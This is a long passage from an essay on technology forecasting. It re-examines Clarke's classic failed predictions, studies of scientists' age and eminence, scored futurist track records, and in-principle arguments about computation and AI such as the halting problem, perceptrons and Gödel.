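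The rocket equation can also be used to work back from Campbell's answer to the speed it implies. A million tons per pound is a ratio of two billion, and a ton per pound is a ratio of two thousand. Their natural logarithms are 21.4 and 7.6. So, leaving aside the weight of tanks and engines, Campbell's rocket had to produce less than three times as much speed as Clarke's, but it had to be a million times heavier because weight grows exponentially with speed. A forecaster who gets a figure like this should check the assumptions about speed before believing it.

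The correct results were already in print. Clarke admits that the papers of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky and Hermann Oberth, the Russian and German pioneers, would have been hard to find, but the Smithsonian Institution had published Goddard's. The Auckland Star's *Voyage to Moon* (1939) shows that the British Interplanetary Society's published designs for a lunar spaceship were reported as far away as New Zealand. Campbell was not the only one to get this wrong. Carter, in *Rockets to the Moon*, reports that in 1938 Science Service, an American science news agency, tried to calm people after Orson Welles's broadcast about invading Martians by saying that a rocket could not carry enough fuel even to escape from Mars. Escape from Mars takes about 5 km/s, and the rocket equation gives a mass ratio of only about 7 at the lowest exhaust speed in the table.

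Carter also describes a better objection. T. O'Conor Sloane, who edited the magazine *Amazing Stories*, thought the acceleration needed to reach escape speed would crush the pilot. Test flights and centrifuge experiments didn't settle the question until the late 1950s. In 1941 nobody yet knew that this objection was wrong, whereas the answer to the fuel objection had already been published.

Campbell's calculation is a failure of nerve, but his conclusion was milder than Clarke's chapter suggests. A newspaper had claimed that a Moon rocket now seemed less remote than television had a century earlier. Campbell noted that negative predictions are always dangerous, then called the claim over-optimistic. He did not say "never", and his judgment is hard to test because it is hard to name an event that would show how remote something seemed.

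### Bush on intercontinental missiles

Bush had directed American scientific research during the war. On 3 December 1945 he told a Senate committee that a 3,000-mile rocket, able to carry an atomic bomb and hit a target such as a city, was "impossible for many years". He was confident that nobody would do it "for a very long period of time to come", and added, "I think we can leave that out of our thinking."

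Despite the word "impossible", this is a claim about timing. The Soviet Union flew an intercontinental missile over its full range in August 1957, the United States did so in November 1958, and both had begun to deploy such missiles by the end of 1959, twelve to fourteen years after Bush spoke. He gave no number, and people can reasonably disagree about whether twelve years is "a very long period". His claim wasn't absurd for a weapon with fifteen times the range of the V-2. The American programme was even further behind. The National Academies' *In War and Peace* (2002) mentions a test missile of December 1944 with a range of 11 miles. Schwiebert, an Air Force historian, later wrote that American ballistic missiles took some $17 billion and ten years of effort.

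Clarke's case against Bush depends on the weight of the atomic bomb. In May 1945 Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, correctly worked out that a very long-range rocket would be more than 90% fuel, and he let his listeners conclude that it was useless because it could carry so little. A few months later the atomic bomb made a small payload worth carrying. The bomb weighed five tons, and Clarke says anyone who knew that could work out that the rocket would weigh about 200 tons. The bomb's weight was secret, so a scientist who read only published work lacked a decisive number, but Bush had it because his office had overseen the bomb project.

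Clarke says the Americans then waited for lighter thermonuclear warheads, which were still unknown in 1945, while the Russians built the 200-ton rocket. Other American experts were already considering the distance. *Where We Stand*, a 1945 report to the Army Air Forces that Gorn and von Kármán reprint, has a figure titled "6000-Mile Rocket".

Bush's forecast is therefore too vague to score as an error of date. His advice to stop thinking about the missile does deserve blame, since a twelve-year wait is a reason to start work rather than to ignore the subject. Clarke used the phrase "the greatest failure of nerve in history" for the American decision that followed. That was a decision about money, which the sorting procedure does not cover.

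### Comte on the stars

Comte wrote in 1835 that people could learn the shapes, distances, sizes and motions of the heavenly bodies, but "can never know anything of their chemical or mineralogical structure". He was ruling out such knowledge by any method, at any date. In 1859, two years after Comte died, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed that each element leaves its own pattern of lines in a spectrum, and astronomers could soon work out a star's chemical composition from its light. By 1901 Newcomb could write that an astronomer identifies the gases in a distant blazing object "as readily as a chemist" identifies an ordinary substance.

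Clarke's excuse for Comte, that no one could have imagined the spectroscope, goes too far. Joseph Fraunhofer had mapped the dark lines in sunlight by 1815 and later saw different lines in the light of some stars. In 1826 Henry Fox Talbot suggested that a glance at a flame's spectrum might reveal substances that otherwise took laborious chemical analysis to find. Both men had published before Comte wrote, but nobody had yet explained that the dark lines in starlight come from the same elements as the bright lines in flames.

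Comte lacked a method rather than a fact, which still counts as a failure of imagination under the procedure. A coder who treated anything derivable in 1835 as known would call it a failure of nerve, but the best spectroscopists in Europe took another 24 years to derive the method. In the second half of his sentence, which Clarke quotes but does not discuss, Comte said people would know even less about any living things on those bodies, and so far nobody has found any.

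### Rutherford on atomic energy

In September 1933, Rutherford told a meeting of the British Association in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine. His Cambridge laboratory had been splitting atoms by firing protons at them. Some hits released more energy than the proton brought, but so few protons hit a nucleus that the process used far more energy than it released. He called it a poor and inefficient way to produce energy.

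Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then living in London, read about the speech in the newspaper. It annoyed him, and within days he had thought of a way to overcome the difficulty. The neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered in Rutherford's laboratory the year before, has no electric charge, so the nucleus does not repel it. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could split two more atoms, and the next round would release four. After eighty doublings there would be about 10²⁴ neutrons, roughly the number of atoms in a pound of uranium. Szilard applied for patents in 1934, but he did not know which element would behave this way, and by late 1938 he had almost given up looking.

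Rutherford died in October 1937. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Berlin, found that neutrons split uranium, and experiments in 1939 showed that each split released more than one new neutron on average. Enrico Fermi's group ran the first reactor, in Chicago, on 2 December 1942.

Clarke considered this a failure of imagination, and there is a good argument for that. Fission was unknown in 1933, and Rutherford could not have learned that uranium behaves this way from the published facts, however carefully he studied them. Every method of splitting atoms that he had evidence about consumed more energy overall than it released.

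The argument for a failure of nerve starts with Szilard, who used nothing that Rutherford lacked and knew less about the nucleus. Physicists had known for thirty years that atoms hold enormous energy. The remaining question was whether one reaction could set off the next, as in an ordinary fire, and Rutherford did not fully work it through.

I think imagination is the better label, because Szilard had shown only that atomic power would be practical if a suitable element existed, and nobody yet knew that one did. Rutherford, unlike Szilard, did not admit that such an element might exist, which closely fits Clarke's definition. But Szilard's example also removes much of Rutherford's excuse. Clarke wrote of the bomb and the reactor that "No scientist could ever have predicted them", yet Szilard had predicted the chain reaction more than five years before anyone discovered fission.

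Rutherford may have meant only that firing protons at atoms would never be a source of power. On that narrower reading, he was talking about a named method and has been right so far. Newspapers tend to drop such qualifications, so a coder should use the fullest report of the speech.

### Outsiders and masters

| Case | Claim type | Actual fault | Clarke's class | Class on re-examination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
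| Newcomb, 1903 | Impossible by known means | Applied a law about one fixed design to every design | Nerve | Nerve, through ignorance more than fear |
| Bickerton, 1926 | Impossible by explosives | Required the fuel itself to escape | Nerve | Nerve |
| Campbell, 1941 | Impractical, very remote | Wasteful path and low acceleration | Nerve | Nerve for the sum; conclusion too vague to score |
| Bush, 1945 | Timing, no date given | Treated a distant weapon as one to ignore | Nerve | Too vague to score |
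| Comte, 1835 | Impossible by any means | Did not allow for a new method | Imagination | Imagination (missing method) |
| Rutherford, 1933 | Impossible, perhaps by one method only | Did not allow for a self-sustaining reaction | Imagination | Imagination, disputed |

The four men whom Clarke accused of a failure of nerve were all outsiders to the engineering they dismissed. Newcomb and Campbell were astronomers, Bickerton was a chemist, and Bush was an electrical engineer who had become an administrator. Pickering was also an astronomer, and Clarke apologised for criticising astronomers so often. Their mathematical skill may have been part of the trouble, because they could produce convincing equations without knowing which design an engineer would choose.

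People who built things were more hopeful. Press Association's *Flight to the Moon* reported in the 1920s that Esnault-Pelterie insisted people would eventually reach the Moon. Langley was right that flight was possible, although his own piloted machine had just failed when Newcomb wrote his second essay.

This rule looks useful, but Clarke's own chapter contains exceptions. Preece, the Post Office engineer who ridiculed the electric light, worked with electricity every day, and Edison later opposed alternating current. Both were insiders, and Clarke classes their errors as failures of nerve.

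The matching idea, that failures of imagination come from masters of a field, has even less support. Rutherford fits it well, but Comte was a philosopher writing about astronomy. Among these cases, only Rutherford's supports Clarke's remark that too much knowledge can clog the imagination, and how to classify his case is open to argument.

Clarke listed only failures, so his list also can't be used to judge how often outsiders are right, and some of the denials in Newcomb's essays have held up. In 1901 he recalled that Congress had paid for a party to go to Texas and try to make rain with explosives, and that the public had mocked the scientists who called the plan absurd. He sided with the scientists, and compared the scheme to raising the tide in New York Harbor with dynamite. In the essay on flying he also dismissed a plan for a balloon that would float because it had a vacuum inside,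 since no known material could withstand the pressure outside. Nobody has built one yet. Newcomb was an outsider in both cases, and he used much the same kind of reasoning as in his famous mistake about flight. Someone who applied Clarke's Law to all three denials would have wrongly expected the explosives to make rain.

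## Studies of age, eminence and old technology forecasts

Clarke collected only failures, so finding out how often elderly or eminent scientists are wrong, or whether forecasters usually expect too little, requires counting the correct forecasts too. Historians of science and economists have done some of this for age and eminence, and a few forecasting enthusiasts have scored old predictions about technology. Hardly any of them set out to test Clarke, so most of their results bear on his claims only indirectly.

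### Clarke's Law as two probabilities

Under Clarke's Law, a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he says something is possible, and very probably wrong when he says it is impossible. If "very probably" has its everyday meaning, he is wrong perhaps four times in five when he says "impossible".

To estimate the second probability, a researcher would need a list of every occasion on which such a scientist said "impossible", including those forgotten because the scientist was right. No such list seems to exist. Collections of famous blunders are easy to find, but they are no substitute, as an invented example shows. Suppose scientists have made 1,000 impossibility claims, of which 950 are right. A writer compiling a book of experts' mistakes finds 40 of the 50 wrong claims and mistakenly includes two of the right ones.

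| | Right | Wrong | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All impossibility claims | 950 | 50 | 1,000 | 5% |
| Claims in the book | 2 | 40 | 42 | 95% |

Anyone relying on the book would think Clarke's Law was right about 95% of the time, when the real figure is 5%. A wrong claim had an 80% chance of getting into the book and a right one about 0.2%, so a wrong claim was 380 times as likely to get in. Multiplying the original odds of 1 to 19 by 380 gives 20 to 1, the ratio in the book. A more diligent writer would make the estimate worse, because each extra blunder he found would raise the apparent error rate while the real one stayed at 5%.

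The same example can include age. Suppose scientists over sixty made 600 of the claims and got 36 wrong, while younger scientists made 400 and got 14 wrong. The older group would err 6% of the time and the younger group 3.5%, so age would matter a good deal. Clarke's Law would still be false, because elderly scientists who said "impossible" would be right 94% of the time. The law requires a high error rate among elderly scientists. Researchers have studied the more modest idea that scientists get worse with age, which requires only a difference between the groups.

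### Age and the acceptance of new ideas

Max Planck, the physicist who founded quantum theory, thought that a new scientific truth wins mainly because its opponents die and a new generation grows up with it, and only rarely because its opponents change their minds. People now call this Planck's principle and often shorten it to "science advances one funeral at a time."

In 1978, Hull, Tessner and Diamond tested the principle on the reception of Darwin's theory. According to Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities, they followed the written opinions of 78 scientists from 1859, when Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, to 1869. The journal's summary is that age did not influence whether a scientist accepted evolution. This is probably too strong, since according to other accounts of the study, the scientists who rejected evolution were about ten years older than those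 who accepted it.

Both accounts can be roughly right, because scientists who accepted evolution may have been younger on average than those who rejected it even if age predicts individual opinions poorly. If 70% of the scientists accepted evolution and ages within each group had a standard deviation of 13 years, a ten-year gap in average age would account for only about 11% of the variation in acceptance. Guessing a naturalist's opinion from his age alone would be only slightly more accurate than assuming that everybody had accepted evolution.

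Later tests have not supported Planck either. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) cites the Darwin study, Gorham (1991) and Levin, Stephan and Walker (1995), and concludes that tests have consistently found little support for the idea that established scientists are slower than novices to accept revolutionary ideas. One study found that older geologists accepted plate tectonics sooner than younger ones, as Hektoen International also reports.

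Mikko Packalen and Jay Bhattacharya searched biomedical papers for then-new terms and checked how long the researchers using them had been active. They found that scientists early in their careers were more likely, on average, to try out newer ideas, as Diverse: Issues in Higher Education reported. This needn't conflict with the other results, because trying an idea means risking part of a career on it, while accepting one can mean only agreeing that someone else is right. The sociologist Bernard Barber suggested in 1961 that age mostly stands in for other things, such as a long list of publications within the old theory and a senior post in an established institution.

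These findings are far from a direct test of Clarke's Law. Darwin's opponents had to decide whether a finished theory was true, but Rutherford had no such theory to judge when he dismissed atomic power. He was 62 and had done as much as anyone to create the new physics of the nucleus, so a scientist can be quick to take up new ideas and still wrongly call something impossible. A scientist may also resist a theory for life without ever calling a machine impossible.

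The choice of cases also creates a problem much like the one with the book of blunders. Scientists came to accept evolution and plate tectonics, so the researchers had to count every holdout as mistaken. But holdouts are sometimes right. In 1903 a French physicist announced the discovery of N-rays, a kind of radiation that did not exist, and the colleagues who refused to believe in it were correct. A fair test of whether old scientists judge badly would have to include ideas that failed, and ask whether age helped anyone recognize that they were wrong.

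### Eminence

Azoulay and his co-authors avoided part of this difficulty by studying what happens to a field when a leading scientist dies. They began with 12,935 elite life scientists, about 5% of the profession, chosen for their funding, citations, patents, prizes or membership of national academies. They then studied the 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still publishing or holding grants, at an average age of 61. To identify the small subfields in which each had worked, they used a PubMed algorithm that matches papers by subject.

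Publication in a subfield rises and falls for many reasons, so simply comparing the years before and after a star's death would mislead. The researchers therefore paired each subfield that lost its star with similar ones whose star had survived, and compared how publication changed in each over the same years, a method economists call difference-in-differences. After a death, the star's collaborators published much less in the subfield, while other scientists published more. In the working-paper version of the study, Azoulay and colleagues estimated the increase among other scientists at 8.6% on average.

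The newcomers mostly came from other fields, although the researchers had expected rivals within the subfield to take over. The newcomers' papers drew on a different literature and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. The prospect of challenging a leading figure was enough to discourage outsiders, and the stars do not seem to have kept them out by controlling grants or journals. Most newcomers entered subfields where the dead scientist had been especially accomplished. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that star scientists tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long".

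This is good evidence that eminence can delay new ideas but much weaker evidence about age, because the researchers compared fields with and without their star, not old scientists with young ones. It also doesn't show that the stars were wrong about anything. A scientist can deter competitors just by being very good, and the researchers did not record whether any of the 452 had called a rival approach impossible. They also warn against applying the result to fields with very small teams, such as pure mathematics, or very large ones, such as particle physics.

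The political psychologist Philip Tetlock tested forecasts more directly in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), comparing experts' forecasts of political and economic events with what happened. The experts whom the news media consulted most tended to be less accurate than their obscure colleagues. Tetlock also found that people who explain everything by one big idea forecast badly. Such people give journalists a clear and confident story, so the same habit could have produced both the fame and the errors, and fame itself was probably not the cause. The result applies only loosely to Clarke's Law, because Clarke's "distinguished" scientists are respected by their peers, not necessarily sought out by the media, and Tetlock's experts were not judging whether a machine could exist.

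The software engineer Dan Luu scored old predictions in 2022 and found nearly the opposite of what Clarke meant when he also blamed an excess of knowledge for bad forecasts. Luu compared futurists from a Wikipedia list with people who had worked in the industries they wrote about. The physicist Michio Kaku had interviewed more than 150 scientists for his 1997 book *Visions*, and argued that physicists were especially good at foreseeing the broad outlines of the future. Luu scored about half the book and put Kaku's accuracy at 3%. Steve Yegge, a programmer who had worked in the technology business, got 4.5 out of 9 for predictions he made in 2004. Luu also rated the private memos of Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s highly, but they were too vague about dates for him to score.

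Luu admits that he chose the good forecasters from memory, which could easily have biased the comparison. Steve Ballmer of Microsoft also forecast badly despite his inside knowledge. He said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would get any significant market share, though his information was as good as what his predecessors had used a decade earlier. His claim was about customers rather than physics, and it is a rare case in Luu's survey of an expert who expected too little.

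### Scoring Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

The largest of the scored collections includes Clarke's own predictions. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI might make this the most important century in human history. Critics replied that people have always been hopeless at long-range prediction. He therefore asked the consultancy Arb Research to score predictions from the non-fiction of three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He reasoned that they were famous for their stories, not the accuracy of their forecasts, so choosing them would not favour people who happened to be right.

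Arb gathered 475 files of books, essays and interviews, about a third of the three writers' nonfiction, and found the predictions by text search and by hand. The scorers marked each prediction right, wrong or ambiguous, with near misses counted as ambiguous. They also estimated how difficult each had been to make, from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). Most predictions had no date, so Arb gave them the average time span of the same author's dated ones. In *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, Leech (2022) calls the results not great, but not terrible either.

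The following figures, from Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, cover predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead. Each cell gives the number right, wrong and ambiguous, then the share right excluding the ambiguous ones.

| Predictions | Asimov | Clarke | Heinlein |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 23 / 29 / 14 (44.23%) | 129 / 148 / 48 (46.57%) | 19 / 41 / 7 (31.67%) |
| About what technology can do | 11 / 4 / 8 (73.33%) | 85 / 82 / 29 (50.90%) | 14 / 20 / 6 (41.18%) |
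| Difficult (4 or 5) | 10 / 11 / 7 (47.62%) | 14 / 10 / 4 (58.33%) | 1 / 16 / 1 (5.88%) |
| Difficult, about technology, and dated | 5 / 1 / 4 (83.33%) | 6 / 5 / 2 (54.55%) | 0 / 1 / 1 (0%) |

Karnofsky gives Heinlein's score as "closer to 35%" in his text but 31.67% in his table. He calls Asimov quite impressive, Heinlein unserious, and Clarke solid but hard to judge, partly because many of Clarke's correct predictions were that progress would not be too exciting. In 1950, for instance, Clarke expected that unmanned rockets would get the first close looks at the planets without landing.

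Subtracting the second row from the first leaves the predictions about how technology would affect the economy and culture. Asimov was right on 12 of 37 of these (32%), Clarke on 44 of 110 (40%) and Heinlein on 5 of 26 (19%). All three did worse on them than on predictions about what technology can do, as Clarke had with his forecast for the Tokyo Olympics.

Luu objected that Karnofsky left out near misses, which Luu would count as misses. The tables group near misses with ambiguous predictions, so the most a reader can do is count the whole group as wrong, which lowers Asimov's score to 35%, Clarke's to 40% and Heinlein's to 28%. A more serious objection concerns what the scorers accepted as a prediction. They marked as right a passage saying that the computer's ability to foster creativity "may well" be used to the full, which no event could have refuted. They did the same for a series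 of questions about whether computers might spoil professional sport. Other predictions they marked as right said only that an existing trend, such as worry about pollution, would grow.

Even so, Luu concedes that the three writers would score well above the futurists on his own list. Nobody can tell from these numbers how far above, because, as Arb itself noted, almost none of the predictions specified a mark that a technology would pass by a given year.

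When two careful people score the same predictions differently, it would help to have a cheap scorer that applies the same rules to everyone. *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* describes an attempt by Jonny Spicer of Sage, a group that makes forecasting tools, to build one from large language models. He gave the models a newspaper article by Asimov and asked them to extract the predictions and score them on Arb's scale. GPT-4o was inconsistent, finding anywhere from 6 to 17 predictions in the same text. A later model, o1, found between 12 and 17.

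In the run Spicer reports, the model found 15 predictions where Arb had found 14. Ten matched, and seven of those got the same score. With so few cases, an agreement rate of 70% is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 93%. Spicer had also adjusted his instructions a few times to bring the model's scores, which were generally harsher, closer to Arb's. The agreement is less informative because it partly reflects those adjustments, and Luu objects that some of Arb's scoring habits were too generous.

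### The same forecaster at 86% and at 3%

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who believes that technological progress accelerates in a predictable way, has had more of his predictions scored than almost anyone. His admirers quote a success rate of 86%, based on his own count of 127 correct or essentially correct predictions out of 147. Luu checked a Wikipedia list of predictions that one of these admirers had cited and judged 4 of the 59 he could rate, or 7%, to be correct. The four included safe predictions, such as that no great economic collapse would stop growth.

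Stuart Armstrong organised two larger checks of the predictions for 2009 and 2019 that Kurzweil had published in 1999. *Assessing Kurzweil*, on the 2009 predictions, treats a true rate of about 30% as much better than chance, because guessing one specific future among many is harder than answering a yes-or-no question. It rates Kurzweil as an acceptable forecaster but a very poor judge of his own record. Luu was less impressed by the evidence, because eight volunteers supplied only 506 ratings for 172 predictions, about three for each.

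The 2019 predictions did worse. Karnofsky reports that 52% were rated false, and that false and weakly false ratings together outnumbered true and weakly true ones by almost three to one. But these figures pool all the volunteers' ratings, and the volunteers chose which predictions to rate. Luu instead averaged the ratings for each of the 105 predictions, on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false), and found that only 3 averages rounded to "true", while 32 rounded to "false".

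*Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions*, a reply on the forum where Armstrong had published his checks, accepts most of this criticism and tries several rules on a cleaned version of the data. Three predictions count as true if the average rating must be below 1.5, 8 if it must be below 2, 6 if the middle rating must be 1, and 14 if the most common rating must be 1. The share of true predictions therefore ranges from 3% to 13%, depending only on the rule. The volunteers disagreed most where the wording was loose. The most common rating for the prediction about cochlear implants was "true", but many people chose 4 or 5, apparently because they interpreted "widely used" differently.

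The reply also defends partial credit. If someone in 1960 had predicted an unlikely event for 2010 and it happened in 2011, strict scoring would count the prediction as wrong, just like one for 1965 that has still not come true, even though the first was off by only a year. Recording the size of the miss, as Fye and colleagues did with their 30% margin, would distinguish the two.

Professionals have not obviously done better than enthusiasts. *The Year 2000*, by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, is one of the best-known professional attempts at long-range forecasting. Karnofsky reports that Albright's 2002 review judged about 45% of its forecasts accurate. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, interpreted the original wording as implying 90 to 95% confidence and concluded that Kahn and Wiener were grossly overconfident.

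Karnofsky draws a milder lesson, that people often get 40 to 50% of their interesting predictions right but undermine them by sounding certain. A forecaster who is right 45% of the time about things most people think unlikely is useful, provided everyone knows the figure is 45%. But an accuracy rate means little without some idea of how hard the predictions were. Kott and Perconti, for example, found the military forecasts of the 1990s quite accurate overall, but those forecasters may have been better than Kahn and Wiener or may only have made safer predictions. Karnofsky lists two further studies, with accuracy rates of 76% and 37%, and says he finds them difficult to interpret for this reason.

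### Too much or too little

The scored collections seem to contradict Clarke's view that forecasters expect too little far more often than too much. In every miss that Karnofsky quotes from his three writers, the writer expected too much or expected it too soon. Asimov thought that by 2014 even ground vehicles would travel a foot or two above the road, and Heinlein predicted that cancer, the common cold and tooth decay would be conquered.

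In a talk at Caltech in about 1970, Clarke made at least six forecasts whose dates have passed, not counting launch schedules.

| What Clarke expected | By when | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A home console with screen, camera and keyboard for exchanging pictures and text with anyone | Within ten years | Came, but decades late |
| A machine that stores a month of dried meals and cooks them to order | Within a couple of decades | Did not come |
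| Enough satellite capacity for all of humanity to pair off and talk at once | End of the century | Did not come |
| Apes or other animals bred and trained as household servants | 2001 | Did not come |
| Ultra-intelligent machines | "Probably" by 2001 | Did not come by then |
| Cities even larger than those of 1970 | 2001 | Right |

Clarke was too bold in five of six cases and too timid in none, although he said only that people could develop the animals "if we tried". He could have found the problem with his satellite forecast by simple arithmetic. He mentioned that the next model would carry more than 6,000 channels. Connecting six billion people in pairs would have taken three billion channels, or about half a million such satellites.

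Clarke's forecast of thinking machines is a more interesting error. He expected them to make any other forecast meaningless, so most of the rest of the talk depended on their not arriving soon. A single failed forecast doesn't prove that "probably" was a mistake, but a forecaster who says it of ten things and is right about one has clearly gone wrong. In this talk, Clarke's confident dates failed much more often than they succeeded.

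He did much better where he gave no date. In the same talk he described an electronic library that would hold any book ever printed, telephone bills that did not depend on distance, and office workers who rarely left home. His usual refusal to give dates would have served him well here. It also protected him, because a forecast with no date can never be proved wrong.

These studies don't settle whether forecasters in general expect too much, because the errors a researcher can find depend largely on the kind of statement he collects. A promise such as "Videophones will be in every home by 1980" is scored as wrong only if it expected too much. If videophones had been in every home by 1965, it would have counted as a success, although it was fifteen years too cautious. A denial such as "Nobody will ever fly" can only err by expecting too little. Arb, Armstrong and Albright mostly scored promises,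 as did Kott and Perconti, while Clarke mostly collected denials.

| Collection | Clear misses | Expected too much | Expected too little |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six cases from *Profiles of the Future* (two too vague to score) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Misses by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein that Karnofsky quotes | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Dated forecasts in Clarke's Caltech talk | 5 | 5 | 0 |

A third sort of error, failing to predict a technology at all, appears in neither kind of collection, because scorers check only the predictions that people made. Scientific American, reviewing Asimov's forecasts for 2014, observed that he did not foresee the Internet. The same article concluded that almost every new technology takes longer to arrive than science-fiction writers imagine. It attributed several of Asimov's disappointments, including the slow arrival of large solar power stations, to people's lack of will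 or desire, since the technology had been ready.

Denials can have a very good record when someone keeps score. Luu reports that the economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of the public bets he had settled, mostly by taking the cautious side against people who predicted something dramatic. He bet, for example, that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and won by a month. His record shows that a person can repeatedly deny other people's boldest predictions and be right far more often than Clarke's Law would lead anyone to expect. But Caplan chooses his bets, so the record doesn't show that denials in general are always right. His bets also had dates, and "not by 2020" is a much safer claim than "never".

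Pessimists generally forecast no better than optimists. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. He was wrong about what was impossible for farming and public health, and when the famines did not come on that scale he changed "1970s" to "1970s and 1980s". Luu looked informally at other well-known pessimists and thought them about as inaccurate as the optimists, for much the same reasons.

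The physicist Gerard O'Neill had already tried to correct for the errors that Clarke described. In *2081*, which he wrote in 1980, O'Neill reviewed earlier prophets and concluded that most had overestimated social change and underestimated technology. He thought scientists in particular expected too many great breakthroughs and underrated straightforward developments from existing knowledge. The second mistake is close to Clarke's failure of nerve. O'Neill's chief example was space flight, which had come sooner than the prophets expected, so he extrapolated boldly from the known facts about rockets. He wrote that a fleet of reusable vehicles of 1990s design, much smaller than the world's fleet of airliners, could carry several hundred million people a year into space and back. He also wrote that by about 2010 there would be many space colonies, with many more under construction each year.

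## Arguments that AI cannot do something in principle

Most of the forecasts in the scored collections included little reasoning, so a failed forecast doesn't show where the forecaster went wrong. Several people have instead argued step by step that computers can't do some particular thing, and a reader can check each premise even when nobody yet knows the outcome.

### A limit that holds for every program

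A proof that goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936 shows that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a program H could solve it. We could then write a second program, D, that reads the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. D runs forever if H answers "stops", and stops if H answers "runs forever". When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H answers, so H is wrong about D and doesn't solve the halting problem.

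The proof assumes nothing about how H works, so it rules out every design, including learned networks and programs that nobody has thought of. A program can still give the right answer for most of the software people actually write, and reply "don't know" to the rest. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to nearly every question about what a program will do, so nobody can write a checker that determines, for every possible AI system, whether it will ever take some forbidden action. Engineers can still prove that a particular system will never take that action, especially if they design it to make the proof easy.

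The theorem also gives people no advantage over machines. A beginner could write a short program that searches for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes and stops if it finds one. Mathematicians have tried since 1742 to determine whether such a number exists, without success, so they can't say whether the program would stop.

### Minsky and Papert on perceptrons

In 1957 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt proposed the perceptron, a machine that would learn to sort images into classes. In its simplest form it multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant *b*, and answers yes if the total is above zero. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, of MIT, analysed such single-layer networks in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). They proved, among other things, that one can't compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. *The Mathematics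 of AI Winters* (2026) sets out the conditions that the two weights would have to meet:

- Both inputs off, answer no: *b* < 0
- Only the first on, answer yes: *w*₁ + *b* > 0
- Only the second on, answer yes: *w*₂ + *b* > 0
- Both on, answer no: *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* < 0

Adding the two middle conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* > 0. Since *b* is negative, *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* is even larger, so it is also positive, which contradicts the last condition. No choice of weights works, however long the machine trains.

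*Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (2026) notes that Minsky and Papert found similar limits for parity (whether the number of inputs that are on is odd) and for whether a figure is connected. A single layer can compute parity if it is given combinations of inputs, but with *n* inputs it needs a combination of all *n*, which soon becomes impractical. Parity is an extreme case, though, because changing any one input changes the answer. *Using Single Layer Networks for Discrete, Sequential Data* describes language data in which a single layer could learn about 97% of the training items when it received them in pairs and about 99% in triples.

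A network with a second layer can compute XOR. One unit turns on if at least one input is on, another turns on unless both inputs are on, and a third turns on only if the first two do. Rosenblatt had shown by 1962 that networks with several layers could compute such functions, according to *Astronomia ex machina* (2022), but there was no widely known way to train them.

Minsky and Papert did not prove that the extension from one layer to many was "sterile". They called this their "intuitive judgment", described confirming or rejecting it as an important research problem, and allowed that someone might discover "some powerful convergence theorem". In the 1980s, researchers instead succeeded with backpropagation, which works backwards from an error in the output to estimate how much each weight in each layer contributed to it. Backpropagation lacks the general guarantee of finding the best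 weights that such a theorem would have given, but it works well enough that developers use it to train today's large language models.

Minsky and Papert's guess was wrong, but it doesn't fit Clarke's definition of a failure of imagination, because they admitted that the missing method might exist. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the usual story is that their book curbed enthusiasm for networks of every kind, though they claimed in the 1988 edition that work had already slowed for lack of new results. If the usual story is right, readers treated a guess about many layers as though the theorem about one layer had proved it.

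### Lucas and Penrose on Gödel's theorem

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas, in "Minds, Machines and Gödel" (1961), used a theorem about formal reasoning to argue that minds are not machines. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), where he concluded that the brain must rely on some physical process that no computer can reproduce. The argument has four steps:

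1. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system that can handle basic arithmetic, and whose rules a machine could apply, leaves some true sentence unproved. This sentence, G, amounts to the claim that G has no proof in the system.
2. A machine that produces truths of arithmetic by fixed rules is equivalent to such a system, so there is a G that it can't prove.
3. A human mathematician can see that G is true.
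4. The mathematician can therefore do something the machine can't. The same reasoning works against any other machine, so no machine is the equal of a mind.

The argument depends mostly on step 3. G is true only if the system is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already pointed out in 1960 that the mathematician can prove only "if the system is consistent, G is true", and the machine can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, she has to know that the system is consistent. Lucas's argument requires her to know this about every system, including one complicated enough to reproduce all her own mathematical reasoning.

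People do not reliably notice contradictions in formal systems. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years building a system for arithmetic, and the second volume of his work on it was in press in 1902 when Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that the system contained a contradiction.

Lucas's answer was that people are fallible rather than inconsistent, because they withdraw a contradiction when they notice it. But programmers can also build a machine that makes mistakes and withdraws them, and step 2 does not apply to such a machine, because Gödel's theorem covers only consistent systems. Turing had made much the same point in a 1947 lecture. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it, but that does not show that other people are more than machines.

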